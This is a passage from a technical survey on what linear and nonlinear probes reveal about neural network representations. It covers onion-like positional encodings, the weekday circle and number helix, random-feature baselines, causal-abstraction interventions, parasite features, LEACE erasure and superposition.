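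The linear edit fails in the small networks because the positions share directions, so no position has a separate subspace to swap. It also does badly in the network with 256 coordinates, where the linear probe does well. That network seems to store pairs of neighbouring tokens, and when Csordás and colleagues edited pairs instead, the success rate rose from 18 to 97 per cent.

The scaled edit works at every size, including in large networks that give each position its own subspace, so its success alone doesn't show that a network stores position by magnitude. The evidence is stronger for the small networks, because the linear edits failed and the gates closed gradually. When the researchers held fixed the parameters that control how the scale changes with position, the scaled edit's success rate at 64 coordinates fell from 87 to 21 per cent.

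Csordás and colleagues suggest that small networks use this encoding to save space. A separate direction for each of 30 tokens in each of nine positions would take 270 directions, whereas the onion needs only 30. But space can't be the whole explanation. In another version of the experiment, the network received a blank token at each step instead of its own last output, so it could not peel. With 64 coordinates it still repeated the sequences almost perfectly, and this time a linear probe decoded 89 per cent of them. A network of that size therefore has room for a nearly linear code, yet it learned a nonlinear one when that suited its decoding procedure.

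The encoding is also specialized for reading a sequence in order and doesn't suit looking up an arbitrary position. Other recurrent networks don't necessarily use it. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports that linear probes recover the number at each position almost perfectly in simple recurrent networks trained on short sequences, but less accurately at some positions in GRUs and in LSTMs, which are also gated.

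### Seven days on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around a circle, and the months around another. The paper's original title said only that not all features are "linear", and the discussion that followed led them to distinguish features that need several dimensions from features that need a nonlinear readout, since a feature can need the first without the second.

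To see the difference, place the days evenly around a circle of radius one, with day k at

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

Now use Monday's own point as the weights of a linear probe. The scores are:

| Day | Score along Monday's direction |
| --- | --- |
| Monday | 1.00 |
| Tuesday, Sunday | 0.62 |
| Wednesday, Saturday | −0.22 |
| Thursday, Friday | −0.90 |

A threshold of 0.8 separates Monday from the rest. The same method works for every other day, so a linear probe with one direction per day identifies all seven without error.

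No single direction puts the days in order, however. Along any direction, the scores rise on one side of the circle and fall on the other, so at most five consecutive days can be in the right order. A linear regression that predicts the day's number, from 1 to 7, explains only 66 per cent of the variance even on this perfect circle, which a researcher could take as a sign of partly nonlinear storage. A linear regression that predicts the cosine and sine of the day's angle instead fits exactly.

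Whether a linear probe works also depends on how the labels group the days. A straight line cuts a circle into two arcs, so a linear probe can separate the weekend from the other days but can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest. By Cover's formula, a line can reproduce 44 of the 128 ways to divide seven days into two labelled groups.

Engels and colleagues call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into parts that are independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be reducible, since knowing one may reveal little about the other. The two coordinates of a point on a circle aren't independent, because a cosine of 1 forces the sine to be 0.

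To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues trained a linear "circular probe" to predict the cosine and sine. They then moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. On questions such as which day is two days from Monday, making this edit in the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 has the circle too, but it answered only 8 of 49 such questions correctly.

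The circle may store the day without being the mechanism for the arithmetic. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. The sum appears at layer 18, but circular probes can't reliably find the answer's month until layers 22 to 25. When the researchers inserted part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February".

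### Between the days and inside the circle

Engels and colleagues also reported that "very early on Monday" shifts Monday's activation towards Sunday, which suggested that the circle might represent time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size to those from clock times. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far in a direction outside the ring changed the prediction by one to two hours, so the model seems to represent time of day along a separate direction.

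Uncertainty shows up in the plane of the circle as a shorter distance from the centre. When a prompt named two days as equally likely, the activation usually stayed near one of them but moved inwards, to a radius 21 to 27 per cent smaller than for a definite day. A linear probe restricted to the plane couldn't read this distance, but a quadratic probe could.

A linear probe on the whole activation might still be able to read confidence. In GPT-2, Engels and colleagues found that the radius varied together with a separate "intensity" direction, so the full shape was more like a cone than a circle. If the same is true of uncertainty in Llama, a linear probe could read it from the position along the cone's axis.

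### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe how three language models store the numbers from 0 to 99. They model the activation for a number a as h ≈ C·B(a), where C is a fitted matrix and B(a) lists nine functions of the number:

B(a) = (a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100)

With a single period, this would be an ordinary helix, a circle stretched out along a line.

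A linear probe can still read a lot from this curved shape. The straight component, which the weekday circle lacks, gives the number's size. The last digit determines the position on the circle with period 10, so a linear probe can identify the digit the same way it identifies a day. It can also read whether the number is even, because the cosine with period 2 is +1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. Evenness is a complicated function of size, since it changes at every step from 0 to 99, so the network has computed a nonlinear function of the number and stored the result in linear form.

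To test whether the model uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activation for a with the fitted helix and measured how much this raised the score of the correct answer. For addition in GPT-J, the helix raised the score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation, 6.13 for its nine largest principal components, and 3.09 for a polynomial in a. The principal components did better than the helix on integer division, multiplication by 1.5, and solving x − a = 0, so the helix probably leaves out some of what the models store about numbers.

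Periodic features don't guarantee a linear readout. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds periodic number features in transformers, recurrent networks and older word embeddings, but a linear classifier can determine a number's remainder after division by the period for only some of these models.

Lee and colleagues list the circle, the helix and the onion as counterexamples to the strong linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent every feature they use as a linear direction. The onion is the most serious case for choosing a probe, because linear probes can decode the circle and the helix once the labels have enough dimensions.

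### A planted feature

A puzzle from BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, provides a small example of a feature that a linear probe misses completely. The puzzle's network classifies short texts by eight properties, such as whether they mention food or a country. One person who published a solution in July 2026 trained a logistic regression probe and an MLP probe for each property on a layer with 64 coordinates. Both probes had an AUROC of at least 0.995 for seven of the properties. For "country", logistic regression scored 0.487 and the MLP scored 0.987.

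The solver first checked whether "country" was a combination of two other properties, as in the XOR example, and found no match better than chance. The length of the activation gave an AUROC of 0.79, so magnitude seemed to matter. A quadratic probe on eight principal components reached 0.973, and its matrix showed that its predictions depended mostly on one direction. That direction was close to the linear probe's direction for "food", and the squared food score alone predicted "country" with an AUROC of 0.976.

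The network thus used one axis for both properties:

| Food score | Far below zero | Just below zero | Just above zero | Far above zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mentions food | no | no | yes | yes |
| Mentions a country | no | yes | yes | no |

The relabelling that worked in Othello fails here. The two answers alternate between agreeing and disagreeing along the axis, so a label for whether they agree is no more linear than "country" itself. Two artificial labels, "food or a country" and "food but no country", would each need only one threshold. Together they determine "country", but nobody would have chosen them without already knowing the encoding.

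This is one person's exercise on a network built to contain such a feature, so it shows that the encoding can exist but not that it is common. The solver also trained a new network against a linear classifier that tried to detect "country". The linear probe's AUROC ended at 0.519 and the MLP's at 0.974, so training pressure can produce nonlinear storage without anyone specifying its shape.

### Evidence from large transformers

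Csordás and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that large language models could also store features by magnitude, because the models have to fit very many features into relatively few dimensions. Studies from 2026 give only indirect evidence of this.

*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) compared probes for social bias in 72 settings across six language models. An MLP beat the linear probe by more than 0.005 AUROC in only four settings, and a probe with an RBF kernel never did. This is evidence against large, easily found nonlinear features, but the sample size was only 300. The paper concludes that at this size, the added variance of nonlinear probes outweighs the benefit of the extra structure they can capture, so the probes could have missed a modest nonlinear signal.

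*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used activations from before a model starts its answer to predict whether the answer would be correct. For GPT-OSS-20B at high reasoning, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.64 and an MLP had 0.76. The paper suggests that the signal survives in nonlinear form. But when the target was the model's success rate, the MLP lost more accuracy than the linear probe at high reasoning. The MLP's higher AUROC could also come from combining several linear features, such as a question's topic and its length.

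*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested whether the answer to a task could be read from a model's middle layers, in 72 combinations of model and task. The logit lens, which applies the model's own output matrix to an earlier layer, succeeded in 61. A version with a trained correction succeeded in one more, and an MLP probe in another five. No method worked in the remaining five. The paper concludes that the five MLP successes reveal nonlinear encoding. But the logit lens reads only along the directions the output layer uses, and the correction is trained to imitate the model's final output rather than to find the answer. The paper didn't test a linear probe trained on the same labels as the MLP. Such a probe might have found the answer along other directions, so the five MLP successes don't show that the encoding is nonlinear.

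## What a successful probe shows

If a linear probe predicts a property on new inputs, the property is linearly accessible in the network's activations. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) argues that this does not show either that the network learned the property in training or that it organizes its activations around it, because linear probes can also succeed on networks with random weights. Researchers often draw such conclusions from successful probes.

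### Random features

A layer with random weights computes many arbitrary functions of its input, and some of them can help a linear probe. In the XOR example, suppose a hidden unit receives a and b with untrained weights of 1 and 2. On the four corners of the square, its output is

ReLU(a + 2b) = 1 + a/2 + b + ab/2

so it already contains some of the product ab. Any other pair of nonzero weights also gives a mixture that includes ab, in different proportions. With enough such units, a linear probe can cancel the terms in a and b and keep ab. The random layer has then done the multiplication, although nobody trained it to.

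Kutluozen and colleagues prove a general version, building on Rahimi and Recht's work on random features from 2007. Suppose a target equals a weighted average over all the random functions a layer might contain. A layer with d random functions holds a sample of them, and a linear probe can average the sample with the same weights. As in an opinion poll, a larger sample gives a smaller error. For k targets, some linear probe has a mean squared error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as

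d ≥ kB²S² / (εδ)

Here B limits the size of the random functions, and S limits the size of the weights needed in the average. S is typically small for smooth targets and large for abrupt ones. A wide enough random layer therefore makes almost any smooth target linearly decodable.

Unlike Cover's theorem, which concerns fitting training labels, this result concerns error on new inputs. It guarantees only that a suitable probe exists, so a researcher with limited data may not find it. It may also require a wider layer than real models have, as Marks's XOR test on LLaMA-2-13B with shuffled weights suggests.

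### Three further tests

Kutluozen and colleagues say that a network has a "linear world model" of some factors, such as the positions of objects in an image, if its activation is a weighted sum of those factors plus a small remainder. Linear decodability is weaker, because factors may be decodable even when they make up only a tiny part of the activation. They propose three tests to tell the two apart.

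Reverse predictivity, which comes from work comparing neural networks with brains, runs the probe backwards. A linear regression predicts the activation h from the factors z, and the score is the share of the activation's variance that it explains:

R²(reverse) = 1 − E‖h − Wz − m‖² / E‖h − E[h]‖²

where E means an average over inputs and m is a constant vector. Suppose an activation has 100 uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance, and two of them store the two factors of interest. A linear probe recovers both factors perfectly, so its ordinary (forward) R² is 1, but the reverse R² is only 0.02.

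The reverse score also has a ceiling, because r factors can't explain more variance than lies in the r directions along which the activation varies most. In the example, the ceiling for two factors is also 0.02, so these two explain as much variance as any two could. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore also report the score as a share of its ceiling.

Spectral concentration is the fraction of variation along each of the r leading directions that is linear in the factors, averaged over those directions. A score near 1 means that the factors linearly account for nearly all the variation along the leading directions, regardless of how much of the total variance those directions carry.

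The last test is transfer, in which the researcher trains the probe in one condition and tests it in another, such as a different drawing style. Changing the test data can make a large difference. Lee and colleagues report that adding and subtracting GloVe word vectors solved 75 per cent of one set of analogies but under 30 per cent of a larger set.

### A simulation and several vision models

To check the tests, Kutluozen and colleagues simulated data with two known factors, the coordinates of a point in a square. They passed each point through 256 fixed random cosine functions and trained a network with 1,024 hidden units, with and without weight decay, to recover the coordinates through a linear output.

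The forward fit was 1.000 both with and without weight decay. The reverse fit was 0.99 with weight decay and 0.78 without it. In an untrained network of the same size, the forward fit was also close to 1, but the reverse fit was only about 0.2. Weight decay probably raises the reverse fit because it penalizes the large output weights that a network needs to read a factor stored at a small scale. The network therefore stores the factors at a larger scale.

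They then turned to DINOv3, an image model trained without labels. They drew 10,000 scenes in each of two styles, with four people and two animals, and used the horizontal position and depth of each figure as the 12 factors. These are the results for a mid-sized DINOv3 and an untrained network of the same design:

| Measure | Pretrained | Untrained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forward R², fixed weight penalty | 0.88 | 0.33 |
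| Forward R², tuned weight penalty | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse R² | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Reverse R² as a share of its ceiling | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation with true positions in the other style | 0.46 | 0.10 |

Pretraining made a large difference on every measure, but the positions explained less than a fifth of the activation's variance. The paper places DINOv3 between a random feature map and a linear world model. On photographs of celebrities, with 40 labelled attributes as the factors, pretrained models reached 28 to 36 per cent of the ceiling, while untrained models reached 7 to 11 per cent.

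A network can represent the factors well and still have a low reverse score. From the smallest to the largest DINOv3 in the study, the forward fit rose from 0.855 to 0.914 while the reverse fit fell from 0.257 to 0.169. There is little reason for a general-purpose vision model to devote most of its activation to 12 positions, and Kutluozen and colleagues don't expect it to.

Another baseline in the paper makes the forward result less impressive. A linear probe on the raw images, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, recovered the positions with an R² of 0.995, better than the probe on DINOv3. The positions were therefore linearly accessible before the network processed anything. Both networks made them harder to recover, the untrained one more so than the pretrained one, so the probe's success is not evidence that DINOv3 computed them.

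The reverse test can also favour an untrained network. On 3D Shapes, a standard set of images showing one object against a plain background, DINOv3's reverse fit was 0.11 when pretrained and 0.67 when untrained. A few simple factors account for most of the variation in these pixels, so an untrained network that stays close to its input scores well. However, the pretrained network came out slightly ahead when the researchers encoded each cyclic factor as a single number instead of a sine and cosine. This supports Lee and colleagues' argument that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature definition and dataset.

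Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are linear and that two depend on variance. A factor that is rarely active, or that the network stores at a small scale or along a curve, can score low even if the network relies on it. Low scores rule out a linear world model of the chosen factors, but high scores don't prove one. When a representation fails the tests, they expect edits along a probe's direction to work less reliably in new conditions, but they have not checked this.

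### When a nonlinear probe succeeds

A nonlinear probe can compute a property from simpler features, so when it succeeds, either the model or the probe may have computed the property. Researchers often try to determine which by comparing the probe with one trained on a randomly initialized model, or by testing it on combinations of features that it did not see in training.

The baseline depends on how the researcher trains the probe. In the DINOv3 experiment, tuning the weight penalty raised the untrained network's forward fit from 0.33 to 0.66. The untrained network's activations had far less variance than the trained network's, so its probe needed larger weights and a fixed penalty lowered its fit more. A poorly tuned baseline can therefore exaggerate the trained network's advantage.

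A strong baseline is also hard to interpret. On ResNet-50, another image model, a linear probe recovered the positions with an R² of 0.95 before training and 0.93 after. The positions are plainly available in the trained network, but the probe's success didn't depend on training.

Even when a probe does far better on a trained network than on an untrained one, the probe may still compute the last step itself. An MLP probe for disc colours showed such a gap on a network trained on Othello games, but it probably still worked out each colour by combining whose turn it was with whether the disc belonged to that player.

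Testing a probe on new combinations guards against memorization. A researcher might train a probe on red cubes and blue balls, then test it on blue cubes and red balls. A probe that has memorized an answer for each combination should fail. Kutluozen and colleagues ran this test on linear probes by holding out half the combinations of two factors, in a checkerboard pattern. On 3D Shapes, the probe scored 0.95 on the pretrained DINOv3 and 0.96 on an untrained version, so passing this test doesn't show that the network learned anything.

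A probe's success on new combinations of features doesn't show that the network, rather than the probe, combined the features. An MLP probe that has learned to multiply them will get new combinations right, just as a network that multiplies them would. If the label is the XOR of only two binary features, testing on a new combination is useless, because the labels of any three combinations are consistent with either label for the fourth.

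### Whether interventions settle the question

If an edit guided by a probe changes the output as predicted, as it did in a network trained on Othello, the network seems to use what the probe found. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, by Sutter and colleagues, shows that this evidence can become uninformative when researchers train a powerful function to make the edits succeed.

They study a method called causal abstraction. Suppose the proposed algorithm has an intermediate step, such as checking whether two objects are the same. The researcher learns an invertible map φ that turns the activation into a new list of coordinates, and reserves some of these for the result of that step. The researcher then runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and replaces the base's reserved coordinates with the source's. Finally, the researcher applies the inverse of φ to get an edited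 activation, and the network finishes its run on the base input from there.

The edit succeeds if the model's output matches what the algorithm would give for the base input with the intermediate result replaced by the one from the source input. Interchange intervention accuracy is the fraction of edits that succeed. Gradient descent trains φ to make these edits succeed, whereas the Othello probe was trained only on board labels.

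The paper's theorem assumes that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can. It also assumes that no two inputs produce the same activation at any layer, which Nikolaou and colleagues have since proved for the last token in almost all decoder-only transformers. At every layer, some activation must produce each possible output. The network must also solve the task and have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. Under these five assumptions, for any algorithm that solves the same task, some φ matches the network to it perfectly.

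Roughly, this is because φ can act as a lookup table. Each input has a different activation, so φ's output can depend on which two inputs an edit has combined. The combined list of coordinates usually matches no real input, so φ can map it to any activation that produces the required answer. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs.

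The experiments show that researchers can often learn such a map. In the first, a small network received two pairs of objects and had to distinguish cases where both pairs matched or neither did from cases where only one did. The experiment compared rotations with reversible neural networks as choices for φ. The match to an algorithm that checks each pair separately became much worse at the third layer with rotations but was almost perfect at every layer with reversible networks, so the apparent difference between layers depended on the map. Even on an untrained network, the match exceeded 80 per cent with the most complex map.

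However, not every algorithm fitted. For one that begins by copying the first object, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent whichever map Sutter and colleagues used. They think their reversible networks were too small for it.

The second experiment used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. In a typical prompt, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model must supply "Juana". The proposed algorithm first checks the order in which the names appear. Reversible networks matched this algorithm to untrained models of every size with 100 per cent accuracy. They also matched it, less accurately, to the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task.

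The largest model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map was nearly perfect from the start. The accuracy of rotations rose with the model's and was nearly perfect only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues think this suggests linear encoding but say they cannot justify the intuition formally. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model, so they too may have learned part of the task.

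The checks used for probes are also useful here. The problem showed up with the untrained models, and again in a test with names that did not appear in training, where accuracy was low.

### Which maps to allow

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept that whether a system implements an algorithm depends on which maps are allowed. They illustrate the difficulty with two circuits that solve the task with two pairs of objects. One circuit stores whether the first pair matches and whether the second pair matches, then compares the two. The other stores only the result for the first pair and the final answer:

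| First pair matches | Second pair matches | Final answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | no |
| no | yes | no |
| no | no | yes |

The second pair matches exactly when the other two columns agree. An unrestricted map can therefore compute the missing result from what the second circuit stores, which makes it look as if the circuit carried out a separate step that it never did. An MLP probe does the same when it multiplies a and b.

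Geiger and colleagues argue that the choice of maps should depend on what the explanation is for, and that generalization and prediction are the best guides. They also write that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that uses a nonlinearly stored variable in this causal sense. That is a practical but weak reason to allow only linear maps, since most of the research they cite looked only for linear structure.

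Linear maps can also mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that a linear map can join two unrelated directions into an apparent feature. When a linear map reserves a single coordinate, copying that coordinate from the source changes the base activation to

h′ = h(base) + (r·h(source) − r·h(base))c

The edit measures the activations along r and changes them along c, and the only constraint is that r·c = 1. A rotation forces r and c to be the same, but other linear maps don't. Suppose u and s are perpendicular unit vectors, where u separates sentences by the subject's gender and s determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. Setting r = u + 0.1s and c = 10s satisfies the constraint. If a masculine and a feminine subject differ by 2 along u and not at all along s, swapping the coordinate moves the activation by 20 along s, so the subject's gender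 now controls the verb's number.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such an edit in Pythia-1B. Copying the coordinate from a sentence about a woman made the model favour "are" over "is", although English has no rule linking the verb to gender and the model doesn't follow one. Their map was only slightly more flexible than a rotation, and they prove that rotations can have the same problem under stricter conditions.

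The same thing can happen with a feature that researchers expect to find. Adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a ten, and earlier research had proposed that Llama-3.1-8B might store whether to carry. With the new map, researchers found a two-dimensional subspace where edits changed the tens digit as predicted. Yet deleting that subspace lowered the model's accuracy on such sums only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while deleting random subspaces left it at 99.12 per cent on average. The model hardly seems to depend on this subspace, unless other parts made up for the loss.

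*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement under interventions does not by itself show where in a network each variable is represented. To distinguish real features from parasite features, Sutter, Yao and colleagues mapped how edits to different points in the two-dimensional subspace changed the output, and compared this with where unedited activations lay. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, the activations of singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For the two parasite features, the unedited activations of both classes lay in a region where the output didn't change, and only the edits moved them out of it.

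## What a failed probe shows

A failed probe shows that one probe family, with one set of labels and training examples, did not recover a property from the activations at one place in the network. It does not show that the network doesn't represent the property at all, which is a much broader conclusion that researchers often want to draw. Lee and colleagues avoid that conclusion in their survey. They cover research on relations between things that rarely appear together in training text, such as companies and their CEOs, and record the result for GPT-J and OLMo 7B as "representation not found".

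### Why a probe can fail

A probe may fail because the activation lacks the information. In a decoder-only model, the activation at one word cannot reflect the words after it. But the activation at the last token almost always differs between prompts, so if the prompt determines a property, the information is there in some form. A linear probe may still fail because the network stores the property nonlinearly, as small recurrent networks do when they mark a token's position by magnitude. The labels may also not match the distinction the network represents, as black and white did not for Othello-GPT, or the property may be easier to read at another layer or token.

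A probe can also fail simply because it had too few examples. Suppose two equally common classes have mean activations a distance 2m apart, and activations vary around each mean with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A simple linear probe uses the difference between the two class means in the training data as its weights. With d coordinates and n training examples, its accuracy on new data is roughly

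Φ(m² / √(m² + d/n))

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. The term d/n comes from small errors in the estimated means, which add up over all the coordinates. With 4,096 coordinates, the formula gives:

| Training examples | Strong feature (m = 2) | Weak feature (m = 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 72% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 62% |
| Unlimited | 98% | 69% |

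A researcher with 1,000 examples might dismiss the weak feature as noise, even though the best linear probe would get 69 per cent of cases right.

### When a linear probe must fail

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that no linear probe has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, under any loss that is convex in the probe's scores, if and only if every class has the same mean activation. These losses include log loss.

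The proof uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. Applied to the activations h in class i, it gives

E[loss(Wh + b, i) | class i] ≥ loss(W·E[h | class i] + b, i)

If every class has the same mean μ, the right-hand side is the loss of a predictor that outputs Wμ + b for every input. So for any linear probe, some constant guess does at least as well.

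The converse also holds for log loss, so any difference between the class means gives a linear probe some advantage over the best constant guess, given enough data. This is because a small change in the weights, starting from that guess, lowers the loss at a rate that depends on how far apart the means are. A simple check is to compare the distance between the class means with the distances obtained after shuffling the labels.

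In the XOR example, the corners where a and b agree, u + v and −u − v, average to zero, and so do the other two, u − v and −u + v. Because the two classes have the same mean, no linear probe can beat guessing on log loss, though an MLP probe succeeds. A linear probe can still classify three of the four corners correctly, because the theorem limits expected loss, not accuracy.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a linear score's AUROC can differ from 0.5 even when the two classes have equal means. Suppose the activation is a single number. All the negative examples are at 0, three quarters of the positives are at +1, and the rest are at −3. Both classes have a mean of 0, so training with log loss gives the probe a weight of zero. But using the activation itself as the score gives an AUROC of 0.75, and a threshold at 0.5 correctly classifies every negative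 and three quarters of the positives.

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, describe a classifier with perfect accuracy but a log loss close to chance, because it always gives the correct label a probability just above one half. Ordinary training would not produce a linear probe like this, since larger weights would lower its loss, but training with a heavy penalty on the weights could. Reporting accuracy as well as loss guards against mistaking such a probe for a failed one.

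### Linear erasure

Belrose and colleagues also use the theorem to remove a property from activations. The class means are equal exactly when no coordinate of the activation is correlated with the label. Their method, LEACE, achieves this with

r(h) = h − M⁺PM(h − μ)

where μ is the mean of all the activations. The matrix M rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the directions correlated with the label, and M⁺ undoes the rescaling. Of all the linear maps (with a shift) that make the class means equal, this one changes the activations least on average.

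LEACE removed 17 dimensions to erase 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT. An older method, which repeatedly trains a linear probe and deletes the directions it uses, removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one. Erasing the tags with LEACE harmed BERT's word predictions most at layer 11, although linear probes for part of speech do best at earlier layers. When Belrose and colleagues erased the tags at every layer of LLaMA 7B, the model's loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. This is good evidence that the model relies on linearly encoded parts of speech.

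LEACE guarantees only that linear probes will fail on the data used to fit it. He et al. erased attributes such as "smiling" from the activations of four image models, using 85 pairs of attributes from a set of celebrity photographs. Linear probes had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the fitting data and between 0.538 and 0.554 on new photographs, depending on the model. MLP probes reached between 0.863 and 0.903, so the activations still contained information about the attributes that linear probes almost entirely missed.

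Even two linear classifiers in a row can recover an erased property. In the XOR example, a four-class linear classifier can identify the corner, and a second can then label two of the four corners "agree". Picking the highest-scoring class is a nonlinear step, which is enough to break the guarantee. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on BERT activations of short biographies, after removing gender with another linear method. With four to eight classes, the first classifier's labels recovered almost all the information about gender. They trained that classifier to reveal gender, so an ordinary classifier of professions may leak less. They also prove, under certain assumptions, that a first classifier with only two classes can't leak more than the linear probe could.

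A property can also be linearly accessible within subgroups even when it isn't in the data as a whole. Among the XOR corners where a = +1, the label depends only on b, so a linear probe can read it easily. In chest X-rays, He and colleagues found a milder case. They erased the presence of a chest tube from an image model's activations. Patients with a collapsed lung are much more likely to have a tube. When the researchers gave a linear probe the diagnosis and tested it separately on patients with and without a collapsed lung, its AUROC was 0.606. This was partly because the erasure fit new images imperfectly, but when they fitted it on the same images, the probe still reached 0.564 and 0.530 in the two groups.

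### Superposition

A network can store more features than its activation has coordinates, an arrangement called superposition. Each feature has its own direction, but the directions can't all be perpendicular, so a probe that reads one feature also picks up parts of others. The network can tolerate this interference if only a few features are active at once. But the interference may make a feature hard for a linear probe to read, even when the activation is a linear sum of features.

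Suppose an activation has two coordinates, x and y, and stores three features along the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.8, −0.6). A researcher trains a linear probe to detect feature 1, but the training data never contain features 1 and 3 together. The boundary with the widest margin between the training classes is x = 0.5.

| Active features | Activation | Trained score: x − 0.5 | Another score: 2x − y |
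| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 0) | +0.5 | +2 |
| 1 and 2 | (1, 1) | +0.5 | +1 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | −0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | (−0.8, −0.6) | −1.3 | −1 |
| 2 and 3 | (−0.8, 0.4) | −1.3 | −2 |
| 1 and 3 (not in training) | (0.2, −0.6) | −0.3 (wrong) | +1 |

The probe correctly classifies the five combinations it was trained on but misclassifies the sixth, because feature 3 cancels most of feature 1. A linear probe that classifies all six correctly exists, but nothing in the training data favoured it. If the three features had perpendicular directions in three dimensions, the widest-margin probe trained on the same five combinations would also have classified the sixth correctly.

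With many features, there may be no linear probe that works for every combination of them. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) estimates that with a million features, 100 of them active at a time, nonlinear methods need about 920 dimensions to recover the features and linear methods need about 20,000. A typical activation has 4,096 coordinates, which is between the two. The formulas leave out constant factors, so these figures show the scale of the gap, not precise limits.

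One experiment tested how probes handle new combinations of features. Each activation was a linear mixture of a sparse set of feature strengths between 0 and 1, and had fewer coordinates than there were features. The label was whether the first feature's strength exceeded 0.5. Some combinations of features appeared only in the test data.

They compared a linear probe with sparse coding, which explains each activation with as few active features as possible. Given a matrix D whose columns are the feature directions, it looks for the strengths z that minimize

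½‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute strengths and λ sets how strongly the method prefers few features. A linear classifier then predicts the label from z. With up to 500 features, the accuracies on new combinations were:

| Method | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Linear probe on the activation | 0.83 |
| Sparse coding with learned directions | 0.92 |
| Sparse coding with the true directions | about 0.97 |

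The result with the true directions shows that the activations contained nearly all the information the linear probe missed. Learning those directions is the hard part. With thousands of features, the learned directions were so inaccurate that sparse coding did worse than the linear probe.

There is little evidence yet that this problem affects probes on real language models. On eight text classification tasks, sparse coding scored 92.38 per cent and the linear probe 92.21 per cent on Pythia-70M. On Gemma-2-2B, a larger model, they scored 95.79 and 95.62 per cent. But these tests did not withhold any combinations of features, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark for natural text does so.

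### Two negative claims and what became of them

Early probes had limited success in reading exact numbers from language models. This suggested that the models' embeddings were too imprecise to represent exact quantities, which would also explain the models' mistakes in arithmetic. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, argue that these probes failed because they did not suit the wave-like patterns in the embeddings. A probe designed for these patterns recovered numbers from the input embeddings of several open models with near-perfect accuracy.

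The shape of a representation seems to affect what a probe can detect. In the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found, a probe that measures only size along a line would miss the periodic components, which distinguish 47 from 48.

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) extends the result to numbers in ordinary sentences. Across the layers of six models, wave-based probes were over 80 per cent accurate in all but two cases and over 90 per cent in most. Part of the older explanation still holds, however, because Kadlčík and colleagues found that differences in how precisely the embeddings store numbers account for many of the models' errors in elementary arithmetic.

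In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues made a narrower negative claim, which has held up so far, that sparse autoencoders do not make probes more accurate. A sparse autoencoder converts an activation into a longer list of features, most of them zero, which a probe can use instead of the activation. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found the same on Pythia-70M, where both kinds of probe scored 92.21 per cent. On Gemma-2-2B, probes on the autoencoder's features averaged 94.63 per cent, one percentage point less than probes on the activations. This replication is fairly convincing because their paper argues in favour of sparse methods. But the claim is about a probe's input, and it is much easier to defend than a claim that a network lacks some property.

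### Making a negative result defensible

A researcher who wants to claim more than "this probe failed" has to rule out the other explanations one at a time.

| Step | Explanation it rules out | What remains possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
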